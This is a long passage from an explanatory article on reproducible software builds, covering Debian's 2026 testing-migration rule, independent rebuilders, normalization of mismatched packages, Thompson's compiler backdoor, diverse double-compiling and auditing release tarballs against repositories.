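Debian made part of that decision in 2026. New versions of packages first enter a branch called unstable. If they pass a set of automatic checks, migration software moves them to testing, the branch that eventually becomes the next stable release. On May 10 the release team announced in Debian's *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages." Since the day before, the migration software has blocked two kinds of package from testing:

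- new packages that reproduce.debian.net can't reproduce;
- new versions of packages already in testing that used to reproduce and no longer do.

The next release is Debian 14, codenamed forky. According to heise online's *Debian 14*, reproducibility used to be a quality goal but now directly determines whether a package can move to testing.

The rule is narrower than some headlines suggested, because a package already in testing that has never reproduced can stay there, and its maintainer can keep updating it. The release team says that all packages must be reproducible, but it doesn't yet count a failure as a bug serious enough to hold up the release, and it won't automatically remove packages that fail. Levsen expects Debian to be fairly lenient about this for forky, and has asked whether the release after it, duke, should aim for no unreproducible packages in the main archive.

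Maintainers can also ask for an exception. In a follow-up message, Paul Gevers (2026) of the release team told them to file a bug report explaining why they can't fix the problem. The team can put whole groups of packages on an allowlist, as it has done for the small packages that make up Debian's installer, and it can ignore the results for a particular processor type. In June, rebuilders reproduced the debian-installer package for the first time, so some exceptions may not be needed for long.

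Levsen's figures for forky date from the day the rule took effect:

| Packages built for | Share reproduced | Source packages marked bad |
|---|---|---|
| Any processor ("arch:all") | 98.3% | 419 |
| amd64 (most PCs and servers) | 97.2% | 512 |
| arm64 (64-bit ARM) | 97.7% | 408 |
| armhf (32-bit ARM) | 97.1% | 507 |
| i386 (32-bit PCs) | 97.0% | 523 |
| ppc64el (IBM Power) | 91.1% | 531 |
| riscv64 (RISC-V) | 91.6% | 338 |

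The two low rates are probably due to unfinished work. The percentages seem to cover only packages that already have a result. For the "any processor" group, It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* gives 23,731 good packages and 414 bad ones, which comes to 98.29 percent. If the riscv64 rate is calculated the same way, 338 failures at 8.4 percent mean the service had checked about 4,000 source packages for riscv64, compared with about 18,000 for amd64.

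Most people who run Debian use the stable release, where the rates are lower. For trixie, released in 2025, the service had reproduced 95.6 percent of the amd64 packages and 91.7 percent of those that run on any processor. It had reproduced only 82.7 percent of trixie's security updates for amd64. That is just 15 failures in a small group, but an independent check would be especially useful for these packages because users tend to install security updates quickly and without much thought. The updates also reach users without passing through testing, so the new rule doesn't directly cover them.

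### Is the test too easy?

Some people on Debian's mailing list called the new test "easy," which is a fair description. The rebuild copies the original environment as closely as it can, so a package can pass even if its output depends on that environment. In May 2026, for example, developers traced inconsistent results for a package called condor to the version of the running kernel, which the build had written into its output. A rebuilder running the same kernel will get a match without revealing the problem. Such a package isn't reproducible by the stricter definition that Lamb and Zacchiroli use, under which the environment shouldn't matter at all.

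Gevers accepted the distinction but replied that the "easy" case is the one that matters to users, who want to know whether someone can reproduce the binaries they actually run. This is surely right for detecting a compromised build server. Knowing that a package builds identically in different time zones doesn't help a user if nobody has compared the result with the file on the download server. The "easy" test also seems fairly hard to pass, since trixie's rates are lower than bookworm's 96.9 percent on the older test, though the two releases contain different packages.

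The critics' point does matter over time. If a package reproduces only in a close copy of its original environment, people can check it only for as long as they can make that copy.

Gevers also acknowledged a more immediate shortcoming, which is that a maintainer may learn that a build failed the test but not why. Many programs contain a build ID, a short identifier that the linker computes from the program's contents, including debugging information. Debian then moves the debugging information into separate packages, which the automatic comparison leaves out. If that information differs between two builds, the comparison may show only that their build IDs differ, not what caused the difference.

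### An independent rebuilder for Arch Linux

A rebuild is worth more when the person running it has no connection with the publisher. Levsen, who presents reproduce.debian.net at conferences, asks audiences whether they really want to put all their trust in one person, and encourages them to set up rebuilders of their own. In May 2026 there were five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. (A user's computer can also demand agreement between several of them before it installs anything.)

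Drexel and colleagues, at the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts, set up one of the installations for Arch. Their server checks Arch's official repositories for new packages every five minutes and divides the rebuilding among the available worker machines. Each package is labeled GOOD if the rebuild matches, BAD if it differs or fails, and UNKWN if no worker has tried it yet.

A university department, or even a committed hobbyist, can afford to check a distribution's new packages. The program that assigns rebuilds to workers can run on a rented server with one processor core and 1 GB of memory. After an initial round on two large virtual machines, the rebuilding moved to a refurbished PC with 16 GB of memory, although the largest packages need a worker with at least 32 GB.

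Arch lagged behind Debian, with 75.8 percent of its packages reproducible in November 2023. That figure comes from the Reproducible Builds project's own tests, not the Lucerne server. The server contributed a list of specific failures to investigate. Sixteen of them involved Certbot, which millions of people use to obtain security certificates for their websites. All the Certbot packages reproduced in Debian's tests, so the fault had to be in how Arch packaged them.

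The mismatch came from the order of steps in the build. The recipe used Certbot's version number to decide which version of a library, python-acme, to install, and then ran a function that updated the version number. The official package had therefore been built with one version of python-acme, while the finished recipe called for another. Arch's equivalent of the .buildinfo file had correctly recorded the version used, so the rebuild exposed a contradiction that nobody had noticed. Nothing suggests an attack, but a malicious version of Certbot could leak websites' private keys, and tampering is harder to detect in a package that never matches its rebuild.

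The researchers also fixed fwupd, the standard program for updating device firmware on Linux. Its build compressed a file with Python's gzip library, which wrote the current time into the header. They sent the fix to fwupd's developers, who quickly accepted it, so every distribution that packages a later version benefits.

The server retries BAD packages indefinitely, with longer and longer pauses, but doesn't test a GOOD package again until a new version comes out. This saves work, but a GOOD result shows only that the package was reproducible on the day of the test. In May 2026 a user called cen noticed that Arch's rebuilder listed the search program grep as reproducible, while cen's own rebuild came out differently. The build downloaded translations from a website, and these had evidently changed since the rebuilder's test. cen proposed that rebuilders also retry GOOD packages at increasing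 intervals, to expose those that reproduce only for a short time after release.

### Collecting reports from ordinary builds

Dedicated rebuilders spend computing time on builds that nobody otherwise needs. Many users of NixOS, another Linux distribution, already compile some packages themselves, which makes an alternative possible. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) presents a system that collects the results of those builds.

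It relies on how Nix, the distribution's package manager, describes software. Every package has a recipe, called a derivation, that specifies the source and all the tools and libraries the build uses. Nix identifies each derivation by a digest, so two people with the same digest are building from the same inputs. Nix also names the output directory after the derivation rather than the files it holds. Two computers that produce different bytes will store them under the same name, which makes it easy to match up the results and spot the difference.

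Nix can run a user-chosen program after each build. Lila uses this feature to compute digests of the finished files, combine them with the derivation's digest, sign the resulting record with the builder's key, and send it to a central server. The server also collects digests from NixOS's official build machines. Package maintainers can see on a web page which packages differ between builders and which have recently stopped matching.

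An experimental installation has collected more than 150,000 reports, which shows that the system can handle a fair amount of traffic. The number of packages that independent builders have confirmed may be lower, since several reports may concern the same package. Coverage depends on which packages people choose to build, so popular packages will presumably get many reports and obscure ones few. Malka and Engelen also concede that only the building is decentralized, since everyone still sends reports to one server and reads them from there.

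### Rebuilding an app years later

The results so far mostly concern recent packages. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, has records that go back far enough to show what happens as apps age. It compiles apps from source, and since 2018 it has run a server that rebuilds published versions and logs whether the rebuilt copies match.

In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this check and that F-Droid had published between September 2018 and February 2026. They excluded more than 16,000 versions that had failed the original check and about 45,000 with no result, so the study measures how well reproducibility lasts rather than how common it is.

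Much of the effort went into recreating old build machines, which an ordinary user would be unlikely to do. F-Droid had used four successive releases of Debian over those years, each with a different default version of the Java development tools, but it hadn't recorded which release it used for which app. The researchers worked this out from publication dates, and when a date fell close to a change of Debian release, they sometimes picked the build machine by hand. They also restored the matching versions of F-Droid's own software, because the current version wouldn't start on the oldest machines. For about 300 app versions, they relaxed F-Droid's rules on where a build may fetch libraries, because the rules had become stricter after publication.

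They rebuilt 15,831 of the versions, or 83.7 percent, and 94 percent of these still matched the published app bit for bit. Together, these rates mean that about 79 percent of the original sample can still be verified, and about a fifth no longer passes a check it once passed.

Missing dependencies caused about 76 percent of the failed rebuilds. An Android build typically downloads libraries from public registries, and some of those libraries were no longer available. In another 10 percent, the app's own source code had disappeared. Older versions failed more often, and only about half of the once-reproducible versions from five years earlier could still be tested.

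Age made little difference once a rebuild had succeeded. The researchers examined 20 of the mismatches and found no embedded timestamps, which had been a common cause of failure in F-Droid's earlier checks. This was expected, because an app that wrote the time into its code would never have entered the sample. In some cases the build had used a different version of a library, as apparently happened with the note-taking app Joplin. In others a different Java compiler had added small helper functions.

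The checking software can change as well. In 2021 F-Droid retested nearly 5,000 older versions in a single day, and no app from before 2018 still matched. Nanni and colleagues suspect that an update to the verification tools was partly responsible and that some of these apps failed even though nothing was wrong with them.

All this limits what a rebuild can establish about an old release. If a library has vanished and the build stops halfway, investigators learn nothing about whether the original matched its source. If the build finishes with a different library version, they get a mismatch that could easily have an innocent cause. The need to investigate often comes late. The SolarWinds backdoor, for example, came to light about nine months after the company signed the file. The best time to rebuild a package is therefore soon after publication, while all its inputs are still available.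 Rebuilders should keep the results, because nobody may be able to repeat the work later.

Decay on this scale isn't inevitable. Nanni and colleagues contrast F-Droid with Nix, where earlier work by some of the same researchers found that more than 99 percent of packages from 2017 to 2023 could still be built. Fewer Nix packages could be rebuilt bit for bit. A ten-year study, which Reproducible Builds summarized in June 2026, found that the share peaked at 93 percent in 2024 and was much lower in the early years. Nix's exact recipes keep packages buildable, but its developers still had to remove dates and other variations from the output to make builds match.

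Debian and Arch protect themselves by storing old packages. Debian's snapshot archive goes back to 2005. Arch keeps packages for a few years and then moves them to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library. Drexel and colleagues point out that smaller projects can't afford to maintain archives like these.

Nanni and colleagues want app developers to store their source code and all its dependencies in a long-term archive such as Software Heritage, and to have the build fetch them from the archive when the original site no longer has them. They also want F-Droid to record the exact build environment of every app. F-Droid has started linking some apps to archived copies of their source, but its build instructions still point to the original sites.

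## Comparing builds that do not match exactly

Under Debian's rule, a rebuilt package passes only if every bit matches the original. Few Python packages would pass this test, and Google's app store alters some Android apps after their developers build them. When a rebuild differs from the published file, someone has to find the difference and decide whether it could change what the program does.

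### Ruling out the wrong source

Often builds differ because the rebuilder started from the wrong revision. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes a rebuild of version 1.5.2 of the Python library freezegun that was labeled 1.5.1. The rebuilding tool had taken the revision from the package's signed provenance, which named the commit that started the release process. That process then made a second commit to update the version number, and the published package was built from the second commit.

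Version tags are not fully reliable either. A paper summarized in Reproducible Builds' *July 2026 report* (2026) tested them on 2,984 popular Python packages, and they appeared to work for 85 percent. For the rest, auditors would have had to search more than 10 million commits. Comparing file contents with the project's history cut this to under 65,000.

### Finding the difference with diffoscope

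If the source is right, the next step is to locate the difference. Take a Java library, which developers distribute as a JAR file, a kind of zip archive. diffoscope compares two versions of it roughly as follows:

1. It compares the archives' listings, which show the names, order, dates and permissions of the files inside.
2. It unpacks both archives and pairs up their files. If one of these is itself an archive, it unpacks that too.
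3. For each pair that differs, it runs a program that turns the format into text. For compiled Java code this is javap, which prints the instructions one per line.
4. It prints the lines that differ, under the name of the file or the command that produced them.

In a library called mima, this narrowed the mismatch to a few instructions, where two compilers had arranged the same test differently. The published version jumped ahead if a value was not zero, and the rebuild jumped ahead if it was zero. The code after the jump was also swapped, so both versions return 1 for zero and 0 for anything else.

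In *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025) ran diffoscope on 12,283 pairs of files that didn't match. The median report was 102 KB and the largest was 3.4 GB. That was too much to read in full, so the researchers sorted the reports with search patterns, such as one that recognizes dates. Timestamps were the most common cause of the differences.

The location of a difference often suggests its cause. IzzyOnDroid, an app repository, tells rebuilders that if only an Android app's manifest differs, the developer didn't build from a clean copy of the tagged revision. But comparing the decoded contents of two files can miss differences between them. *Reproducible Android apps* (Grote, 2018) reported a mismatch in the messaging app Briar where the decoding program showed no difference in resources.arsc, and only the checksum in the archive listing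 revealed that its bytes had changed.

### Signatures that a rebuilder can't recreate

Some differences are intentional. If a publisher puts a signature inside the file, no honest rebuild can match it, because the rebuilder doesn't have the publisher's secret key. Debian's developers discussed this in a thread that includes *concrete steps for improving apt downloading security and privacy* (Steiner, 2014). When Steiner proposed adding signatures to Debian's package files, Paul Wise objected that each package's digest would then depend on who had signed it. He preferred to keep signatures in separate files.

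Publishers for Windows, macOS and Android usually have to put the signature inside the program, because those systems look for it there. When Tor Browser 6.0 introduced code signing on macOS, a user called Tuuranton asked why the download's digest began with 0f4f when the one in Tor's published list began with d68d. The two differed because the published digest was for the file before signing.

Reproducible Builds' *Embedded signatures* describes three ways to compare a signed file with a rebuilt one: strip the signature from the published file, skip it during the comparison, or copy it into the rebuilt file. Tor strips the signatures from its Windows installers, and in November 2023 Nicolas Vigier added a command that does this and then checks the digests.

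Stripping at first gave the wrong digest, according to a Tor Project bug report. Windows programs carry a checksum in their header. NSIS, the tool that made the installers, appended compressed data to a program without updating this checksum, so the unsigned installer contained a wrong value. The stripping tool corrected the checksum, which made the digests differ even though the installer's contents were intact.

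macOS was harder. Georg Koppen, a Tor developer who posts as gk, pointed out in 2018 that nothing directly linked the disk image that rebuilders had reproduced to the one that Tor shipped. (The exchange is in Torres-Arias (2018), in *Reproducible Builds Summit*.) Just over a year later, stripping the signature from a macOS update file still didn't give back the unsigned file, because the contents had been signed too, as Koppen explained in a bug report of January 2020.

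A rebuilder can also copy the published signature into the rebuild. Apache Tomcat, a server for Java web applications, publishes its Windows signatures as separate files alongside the source. The build merges them into the unsigned programs, so anyone can produce a byte-for-byte copy of the signed installer. F-Droid copies the signature from a developer's Android app onto its own rebuild. Modern Android signatures cover everything in the file except the block that holds the signature, so the copied signature is valid only if the rest of the rebuild is identical. A report in F-Droid's *com.github.muellerma.mute reminder 20.apk.diffoscope* shows a case where the signature required a digest beginning b216 but the rebuilt app's began b627, so Android's checking tool rejected it.

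### Signal and the Play Store

The messaging app Signal instead leaves signatures out of the comparison. It has offered reproducible Android builds since March 2016, when *Reproducible Signal builds for Android* (moxie0, 2016) announced them. Users build the app from source and run a script called apkdiff.py, which unpacks their build and the copy from their phone and compares the files inside, except those that hold signatures.

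In October 2025 the comparison was failing for a different reason. Google's Play Store had been adding attributes to some of the app's XML files, mostly related to languages and resources. Greyson Parrelli, a Signal developer quoted in Reproducible Builds' *October 2025 report* (2025), explained that the script couldn't skip a whole file this time and would have to evaluate individual differences. Parrelli had been reluctant to do this because it would complicate a very readable script, but he saw no other reasonable option.

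Signal's fix, *Update reproducible build script to handle acceptable resource differences*, added 1,736 lines across eight files. It also removed a sentence from the instructions that called the script "short and easy to examine." In the instructions, Signal now tells users that the script skips signing information and "extra harmless metadata added by the Play Store," but still promises that a match means the phone is running exactly the published code.

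That promise now depends on Signal's list of acceptable differences. Reproducible Builds warns that such a tool must be very easy to audit, because users otherwise can't tell whether it ignores bytes that change how the program behaves. Tor's developers raised a related objection years earlier, when they were considering Signal's script as a model. The script then skipped resources.arsc entirely, which Tor developer gk called "wallpapering over the underlying problem." That criticism was fair when developers could fix the problem in their own build, but Signal can't fix differences that the Play Store introduces.

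The store also sends different phones different files, chosen to suit their processors and screens. In the Reproducible Builds mailing-list thread *can device-specific binaries ever be considered meaningfully reproducible*, one contributor worried that two friends with different phones would have nothing in common to compare. Another replied that this only means there are more files to reproduce, much as Debian has separate packages for each type of processor.

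### Normalization

Signal's script is an example of normalization, which Java researchers call canonicalization. Before comparing two files, the rebuilder applies a function N that removes or standardizes whatever is judged harmless. Files a and b count as equivalent when N(a) = N(b).

In the two-file archive from earlier, N could delete the day and sort the files by name. The archives 185287 and 297195 then both become 1527, so they are equivalent. If an attacker changes the contents of file 2 from 7 to 4, the first archive becomes 185284 and N turns it into 1524, so the change is still visible.

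Any function N gives a consistent notion of equivalence. Identical files are always equivalent, and if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. (A rule that accepts numbers within a small tolerance, as some checks on model weights do, lacks the second property, because small differences can add up.) For security, equivalent files must also behave the same way. No program can decide this in general, so N should be designed to treat files as different unless they are known to behave the same way.

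### A safe normalization for Python packages

Dietrich and White built a normalizer called daleq4py for wheels, the ready-to-install packages that most Python users download. It follows an earlier tool, daleq, which compares compiled Java code.

Their example is the package absl_py 2.2.1. A file in it called WHEEL names the tool that built the package, setuptools 75.6.0. Suppose a rebuilder uses setuptools 80.0.0. That one line changes, and so does a second file, RECORD, which lists the digest of every other file in the package. daleq4py handles this in four steps:

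1. It turns each wheel into a table of facts. These include every line of metadata and the digests of the program files. For Python files it also computes a digest of the code with comments removed and formatting standardized.
2. It applies rules written in datalog, a language for logical deduction. One rule deletes the name of the build tool if it is on a list of trusted tools. Another deletes the facts from RECORD, since step 1 has already computed the digests afresh. For Python files, a third keeps only the digest of the standardized code.
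3. It removes its notes on which rule produced each fact, after saving them for reviewers.
4. It compares the two tables as text.

Here the tables match. If an attacker had added malicious code to one of the Python files, the digest of the standardized code would have changed and the comparison would have failed. A malicious dependency would also show up, because the rules standardize how dependencies are written but keep the list. An attacker could still falsify the name of the build tool, but installing or running the package doesn't normally depend on it.

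### Results for Python and Java

Dietrich and White started with 12,180 releases of popular packages on PyPI, Python's public registry, and set aside 1,731 that contained compiled components. They tried to rebuild the rest with two tools, macaron and OSS Rebuild. macaron, from Oracle, looks for the source in signed provenance or, failing that, in package metadata and version tags. *Unlocking Reproducibility* (Hassanshahi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes macaron's version for Java, which also works out the build commands from the project's automated workflows. OSS Rebuild is a Google project that rebuilds packages from several registries and publishes provenance for them, without any work by the original developers (Suozzo, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*).

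| | macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases attempted | 10,449 | 10,449 |
| Rebuilt | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Bitwise identical to the published wheel | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
| Rebuilt from confirmed equivalent source | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| Equivalent according to daleq4py | 3,588 (60.2% of the row above) | 4,374 (78.9% of the row above) |

The percentages in the last row look better partly because they leave out rebuilds whose source the researchers couldn't confirm. Of all the releases attempted, macaron rebuilt about 10 percent bit for bit and OSS Rebuild about 11 percent, while they produced equivalent wheels for about 34 and 42 percent, respectively. Normalization still yields three to four times as many usable results.

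It also leaves 2,372 macaron rebuilds and 1,167 OSS Rebuild rebuilds that differ even though their source matched. Dietrich and White expect further rules to account for more of these, so they regard their rates as a lower bound. That is true as long as each new rule is sound, but each one also makes it slightly easier for an attacker to hide a malicious change.

Normalization has done less for Java. Of the 12,283 mismatched pairs that Sharma and colleagues collected, the normalizer in OSS Rebuild made 1,165 identical, or 9.48 percent. It mostly standardizes archive details such as file order and dates. The researchers' own version, Chains-Rebuild, also cleans up Java's metadata files and made 24.72 percent of the pairs identical. They then tried jNorm, which standardizes compiled code, on the 898 pairs whose code differed. It made 267 identical and crashed on 153. Adding these 267 to the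 Chains-Rebuild total gives 26.89 percent.

jNorm's developers had reported success rates of up to 99 percent, but they had built their test files on one machine and changed only the version of the Java tools. Published files and their rebuilds differ in many more ways. Sharma and colleagues regard canonicalization as a partial workaround and would rather see developers fix the builds. They also warn that careless rules can hide meaningful differences.

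### Hiding a change in what N discards

Deleting an Android app's signature before comparison is riskier than deleting the name of a build tool, because the block that holds the signature can also hold other data, and adding data there doesn't invalidate the signature. Stegerman (2023) demonstrated this in *hiding data/code in Android APK embedded signatures* with an app that reads this block in its own file and looks for a hidden payload. Two copies of the app carry the same valid signature, but one displays "nothing to see here..." and the other displays "This is the payload."

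If N deletes the signing block, N(a) = N(b) for these two copies, although they behave differently. Copying the whole block onto a rebuild would be no safer, because that would copy the payload too. A safer N would delete only the signature and report anything else in the block.

Even an ordinary signature can affect what an app does. In *Embedded signatures discussion*, Hoffmann (2020) doubted that it helps users much to hear that two apps are identical apart from their signatures, because the apps may still behave differently. According to Reproducible Builds' *Clarify Android/apk situation in docs/embedded-signatures/*, an Android app can look up who signed it and act accordingly, and apps signed with the same key may gain access to each other's private data.

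jNorm takes a similar risk with Java. It deletes a file called module-info.class because the file records the version of the compiler. But the same file also declares which other modules a program needs and which parts of itself it opens to them, and a change to those declarations would disappear as well.

Dietrich and White think their rules are safe because they designed each one to remove only information that doesn't affect behavior. They checked this by careful review, not by a machine-checked proof. Writing the rules in Datalog makes them short enough to review, and daleq4py records which rules it applied to which facts, so an engineer can question a particular verdict. The record is incomplete, however, because it omits some of the conditions that the rules tested. An attacker might also add metadata that imitates the digests daleq4py computes, so the tool renames any such entry and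 issues a warning.

They also argue that strict comparison weakens security. It would raise an alarm for more than 80 percent of successful rebuilds, and engineers who see that many false alarms stop reading them. This is a good argument for normalizing, though it doesn't show that any particular rule is sound.

The rule about comments is the hardest to defend in the strictest sense, because a Python program can open its own source file and run instructions hidden in a comment. But the code that reads the comment would have to be in the published source already, since daleq4py would detect it if it appeared only in the wheel. The same is true of Stegerman's app. An intruder who controls only the build server would gain little from such a rule if the published source has no code that reads comments. A dishonest developer could gain more, by publishing a harmless-looking function that reads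 comments and adding the payload during the build.

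## What a matching rebuild cannot rule out

If a rebuild matches the published file bit for bit, an attacker cannot have hidden anything in comments or signing blocks. But the program can still be malicious, either because the compiler adds a backdoor to everyone's build or because the backdoor is already in the source.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described the compiler attack in his 1984 award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack works because programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler binary to compile each new version. A binary can therefore contain information that is no longer in the source.

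Thompson's harmless example is the code \v, which stands for a vertical tab. If a programmer uses \v in the compiler's source, the old compiler rejects it as unknown. So the programmer writes the tab's character number, 11, then compiles the source and installs the result. The new compiler accepts \v, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v. Later versions will still translate \v to 11, although the number no longer appears in the source.

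An attacker can make a backdoor persist in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognizes login, the Unix program that checks passwords. When the compiler translates login, it now produces a version that also accepts a password known to the attacker.
2. The attacker adds more code, which recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the result. To do this it has to be self-reproducing, meaning that it can output an exact copy of itself.
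3. The attacker compiles this source with a clean compiler and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

Anyone who compiles the clean source with the official compiler now gets another backdoored compiler, and the login program stays compromised "with no trace in source anywhere." Rebuilders who use this compiler all produce the same backdoored login program and report a match.

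Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force study of Multics, an earlier operating system. Drexel and colleagues attribute the study to Paul Karger and Roger Schell. The attack can end if the compiler's source changes so much that the inserted code no longer recognizes it. But Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, points out that an attacker can include many narrow recognition rules, so that some still work when others fail. If the inserted code malfunctions, programmers may mistake it for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

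### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's dissertation develops a test for such compilers from a very short message that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Let cA be the compiler binary under test and sA its published source. The compiler that supposedly built cA is its parent, often an older version, and sP is the parent's source. The tester also needs a separate compiler, cT. If compile(s, c) is the binary that compiler c produces from source s, the test has four steps:

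1. Repeat the publisher's own build of cA and check that the result is identical. A backdoored compiler passes this step too, but a failure shows that the tester doesn't control all the inputs.
2. Compile the parent's source with the separate compiler: stage1 = compile(sP, cT).
3. Compile the source under test with the result: stage2 = compile(sA, stage1).
4. Compare stage2 with cA, bit for bit.

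Different compilers produced stage1 and the real parent, so the two will contain different instructions. But both should behave as sP specifies, so they should give the same output when they compile sA. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints 2+2. Two compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both will print 4. The test therefore doesn't require two different compilers to produce the same binary from the same source, which would be extremely unlikely.

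Many compilers compile themselves, which makes sP and sA the same. In that case the test would expose Thompson's compiler as follows:

| Step | Honest compiler | Thompson's compiler |
|---|---|---|
| cA compiles sA | Identical to cA | Identical to cA, including the backdoor |
| cT compiles sA, giving stage1 | Clean, but with different bytes from cA | Clean, but with different bytes from cA |
| stage1 compiles sA, giving stage2 | Identical to cA | Clean, so different from cA |

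If stage2 matches cA, then cA does what sA specifies, provided that certain assumptions hold. Wheeler proved this in formal logic with an automated theorem prover. The main assumptions are:

- Neither cT nor anything else used in the test contains malicious code that would affect the result. cT may be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't matter here.
- cT handles the programming language as sP requires, including any nonstandard features.
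- The compiler that sP describes is deterministic.

A second proof shows that a compiler that hasn't been tampered with always matches under normal conditions, so a mismatch means that some assumption is false. The cause could be an attack or an ordinary bug. A match doesn't show that the compiler is safe, because someone still has to review the source code, sA and sP, for malicious code.

Wheeler tried the method on GCC, on tcc (a small C compiler), and on two small Lisp compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted. Several attempts on GCC failed before one worked. Testing tcc exposed a bug in how it converted 8-bit values.

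Even if cT is trustworthy, it may be too slow or limited for everyday work. Using it to check another compiler is also safer than using it for everything, because an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers instead of just cT.

Another objection comes from an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that two compilers might well share a bug but are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident. This is convincing, but someone could still have corrupted both on purpose. Testers can reduce that risk by repeating the test with other compilers, or with one they have never released.

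In a 2013 post on its build system, the Tor Project suggested another way to hinder attackers, which is to compile the same program on several types of processor. A backdoor would then need working machine code for every type.

### Bootstrappable builds

Someone had to compile cT as well. Bootstrappable builds aim to avoid relying on any ready-made compiler. They start from a binary seed small enough for a person to check byte by byte. The seed builds a slightly more capable tool from source, which builds a better one, and so on up to a modern compiler. Some languages make this difficult. Drexel and colleagues give the example of Java's development kit, which is written in Java and needs an existing copy of itself to build.

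As of August 2025, the live-bootstrap project was trying to automate the whole path from a minimal set of seeds to a working operating system, with reproducible results (Reproducible Builds, 2025). In *Trusting your computing with Lance and Anton* (Bressers, 2026), security engineer Lance Vick said that work over about three years had made it possible to get from roughly 186 bytes of machine code to modern compilers and a modern Linux distribution. Vick credits Guix as the first distribution to build a major portion of its system this way. StageX, which Vick helped start, builds its entire distribution from the seed, and Vick says that separate builders get identical binaries every time. Vick sells hosting based on this work, but others can test whether the binaries match by repeating the build.

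Debian hasn't reached this point. A January 2026 mailing-list post, *Duplicate Debian packages with matching name-version-arch problem*, proposes that each Debian release be able to rebuild itself bit for bit. Thompson's compiler would pass that test because it reproduces itself. The post presents the goal as a step towards bootstrapping, because builders would no longer depend on old packages that may be impossible to rebuild.

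Bootstrapping still leaves a lot of source code to review, including that of every intermediate tool. The seed must also run on a processor, and Thompson warned that a backdoor in a processor's microcode, its lowest level of instructions, would be almost impossible to detect.

### Release archives that differ from the repository

Even with a clean compiler, a rebuild reproduces any backdoor in the source, much as retraining a model on poisoned data would reproduce the effects of that data. Levsen tells audiences that reproducible builds are "an important building block", "Nothing more, nothing less." In 2024, a maintainer of the compression tool xz put a backdoor in version 5.6.1. In *Upstream package sources*, Candau rebuilt Arch Linux's package of that version and the result matched the original, even though part of the malicious code was only in the release archive.

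A release archive, or tarball, is a compressed file of source code that developers publish for each version. Hosting sites can generate one automatically from a commit in the project's version-control repository, but many developers make their own. Candau explains that developer-made archives are easier for distributions to package because they already include things like build scripts, translations and manual pages. Developers have also signed them more often than other kinds of source.

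The extra files make it hard to tell whether the archive matches the repository. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (Josefsson, 2025) says there are many of them, mostly generated files and copies of other projects' code. Josefsson calls auditing them across a whole distribution "hard and boring work" and would rather people spend that time on the code in the repository.

Generated files can also hide code from anyone who reads only the source. Python, for example, saves compiled copies of programs in cache files. Ohm, Pohl and colleagues showed that an attacker can put malicious code in a cache file that still passes Python's integrity checks (summarized in Reproducible Builds, March 2026). About 12,500 packages on PyPI include cache files. The researchers found no malware that used this method.

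Arch has decided to rely more on sources that outsiders can easily inspect, such as Git commits. Candau argues that transparent sources matter more than signed ones if a distribution has to choose between them.

### debaudit

Debian traditionally trusted the archives its maintainers uploaded, according to *New supply-chain security tool*, a mailing-list message that introduced backseat-signed. This program could confirm that a particular repository snapshot matched an archive in Debian, but it couldn't find the right snapshot.

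Lucas Nussbaum's debaudit service automates more of the work with two tools. One, orig-check, tries to obtain the project's release archive again and compares it with Debian's copy. The other, git2dsc, starts from the maintainer's Git repository and tries to recreate the Debian source package, which adds Debian's own files to the release archive.

Nussbaum (2026) reported in *Include git commit id and git tree id in .changes files* that 22,016 packages in Debian unstable, or 57 percent, had an archive bitwise identical to a fresh download. According to a reply in the same January thread, about 8 percent could not be proven to match and needed manual review. Many of the rest presumably match after normalization, like emacs-llama, whose two archives differ only in the name of the top directory. git2dsc could verify about 75 percent of source packages, and about 7,000 remained untraced.

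Of the 22,016 identical archives, 7,769 include the ID of the Git commit they came from, which helps auditors find the right revision. But in 815 packages, the ID in Debian's archive differed from the one in a fresh download. Mismatches were much more common with tag2upload, a service that creates source packages from signed Git tags. Among new versions uploaded through it, only 48 of the 191 IDs that Nussbaum could compare matched, against 4,380 of 4,635 for other uploads. Some mismatches arose because maintainers had repacked the archive, so a different ID is weak evidence of tampering.

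The reply also calls for maintainers to record which commit they mean to upload. Auditors can already find discrepancies with enough effort, but they struggle to tell an accident from malice. If a maintainer had named one commit and uploaded something else, the mismatch would be harder to explain as an accident.

debaudit doesn't fully connect Debian's packages to the code that a project's developers have reviewed. When orig-check compares Debian's copy with the official archive, it will report a match even if the project's own maintainer put malicious code in that archive.

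### VCAligner

VCAligner, a method developed at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compares archives directly with repositories. It produced the earlier figures on version tags, which Reproducible Builds (2026) summarized in July. The researchers drew their packages from the 4,000 most-downloaded Python projects linked to public GitHub repositories.

VCAligner ignores tags and builds an inverted index of the project's history, which lists the commits that contain each version of a file. Suppose a release has three files. The first appears in commits 1 to 5, the second in 3 to 6, and the third in 4 to 9. Only commits 4 and 5 contain all three, so an auditor can ignore the rest.

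For the roughly 450 packages where tags failed, this cut the average search from about 23,000 commits to about 145, if the totals before and after cover the same packages.

Some files in an archive may have no match in the repository. The researchers call added files "Path Phantoms" and files with altered contents "Blob Phantoms." In most packages these differences have innocent causes, but an attacker could add a file to inject code or alter one to tamper with existing code, so auditors still have to examine the differences.

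The method also works only when the repository to search is known. *PyRadar* (2024) found that existing tools could identify the repository for at most 70.5 percent of PyPI releases, so results for popular packages with known repositories probably overstate how well such checks would work across all of PyPI.

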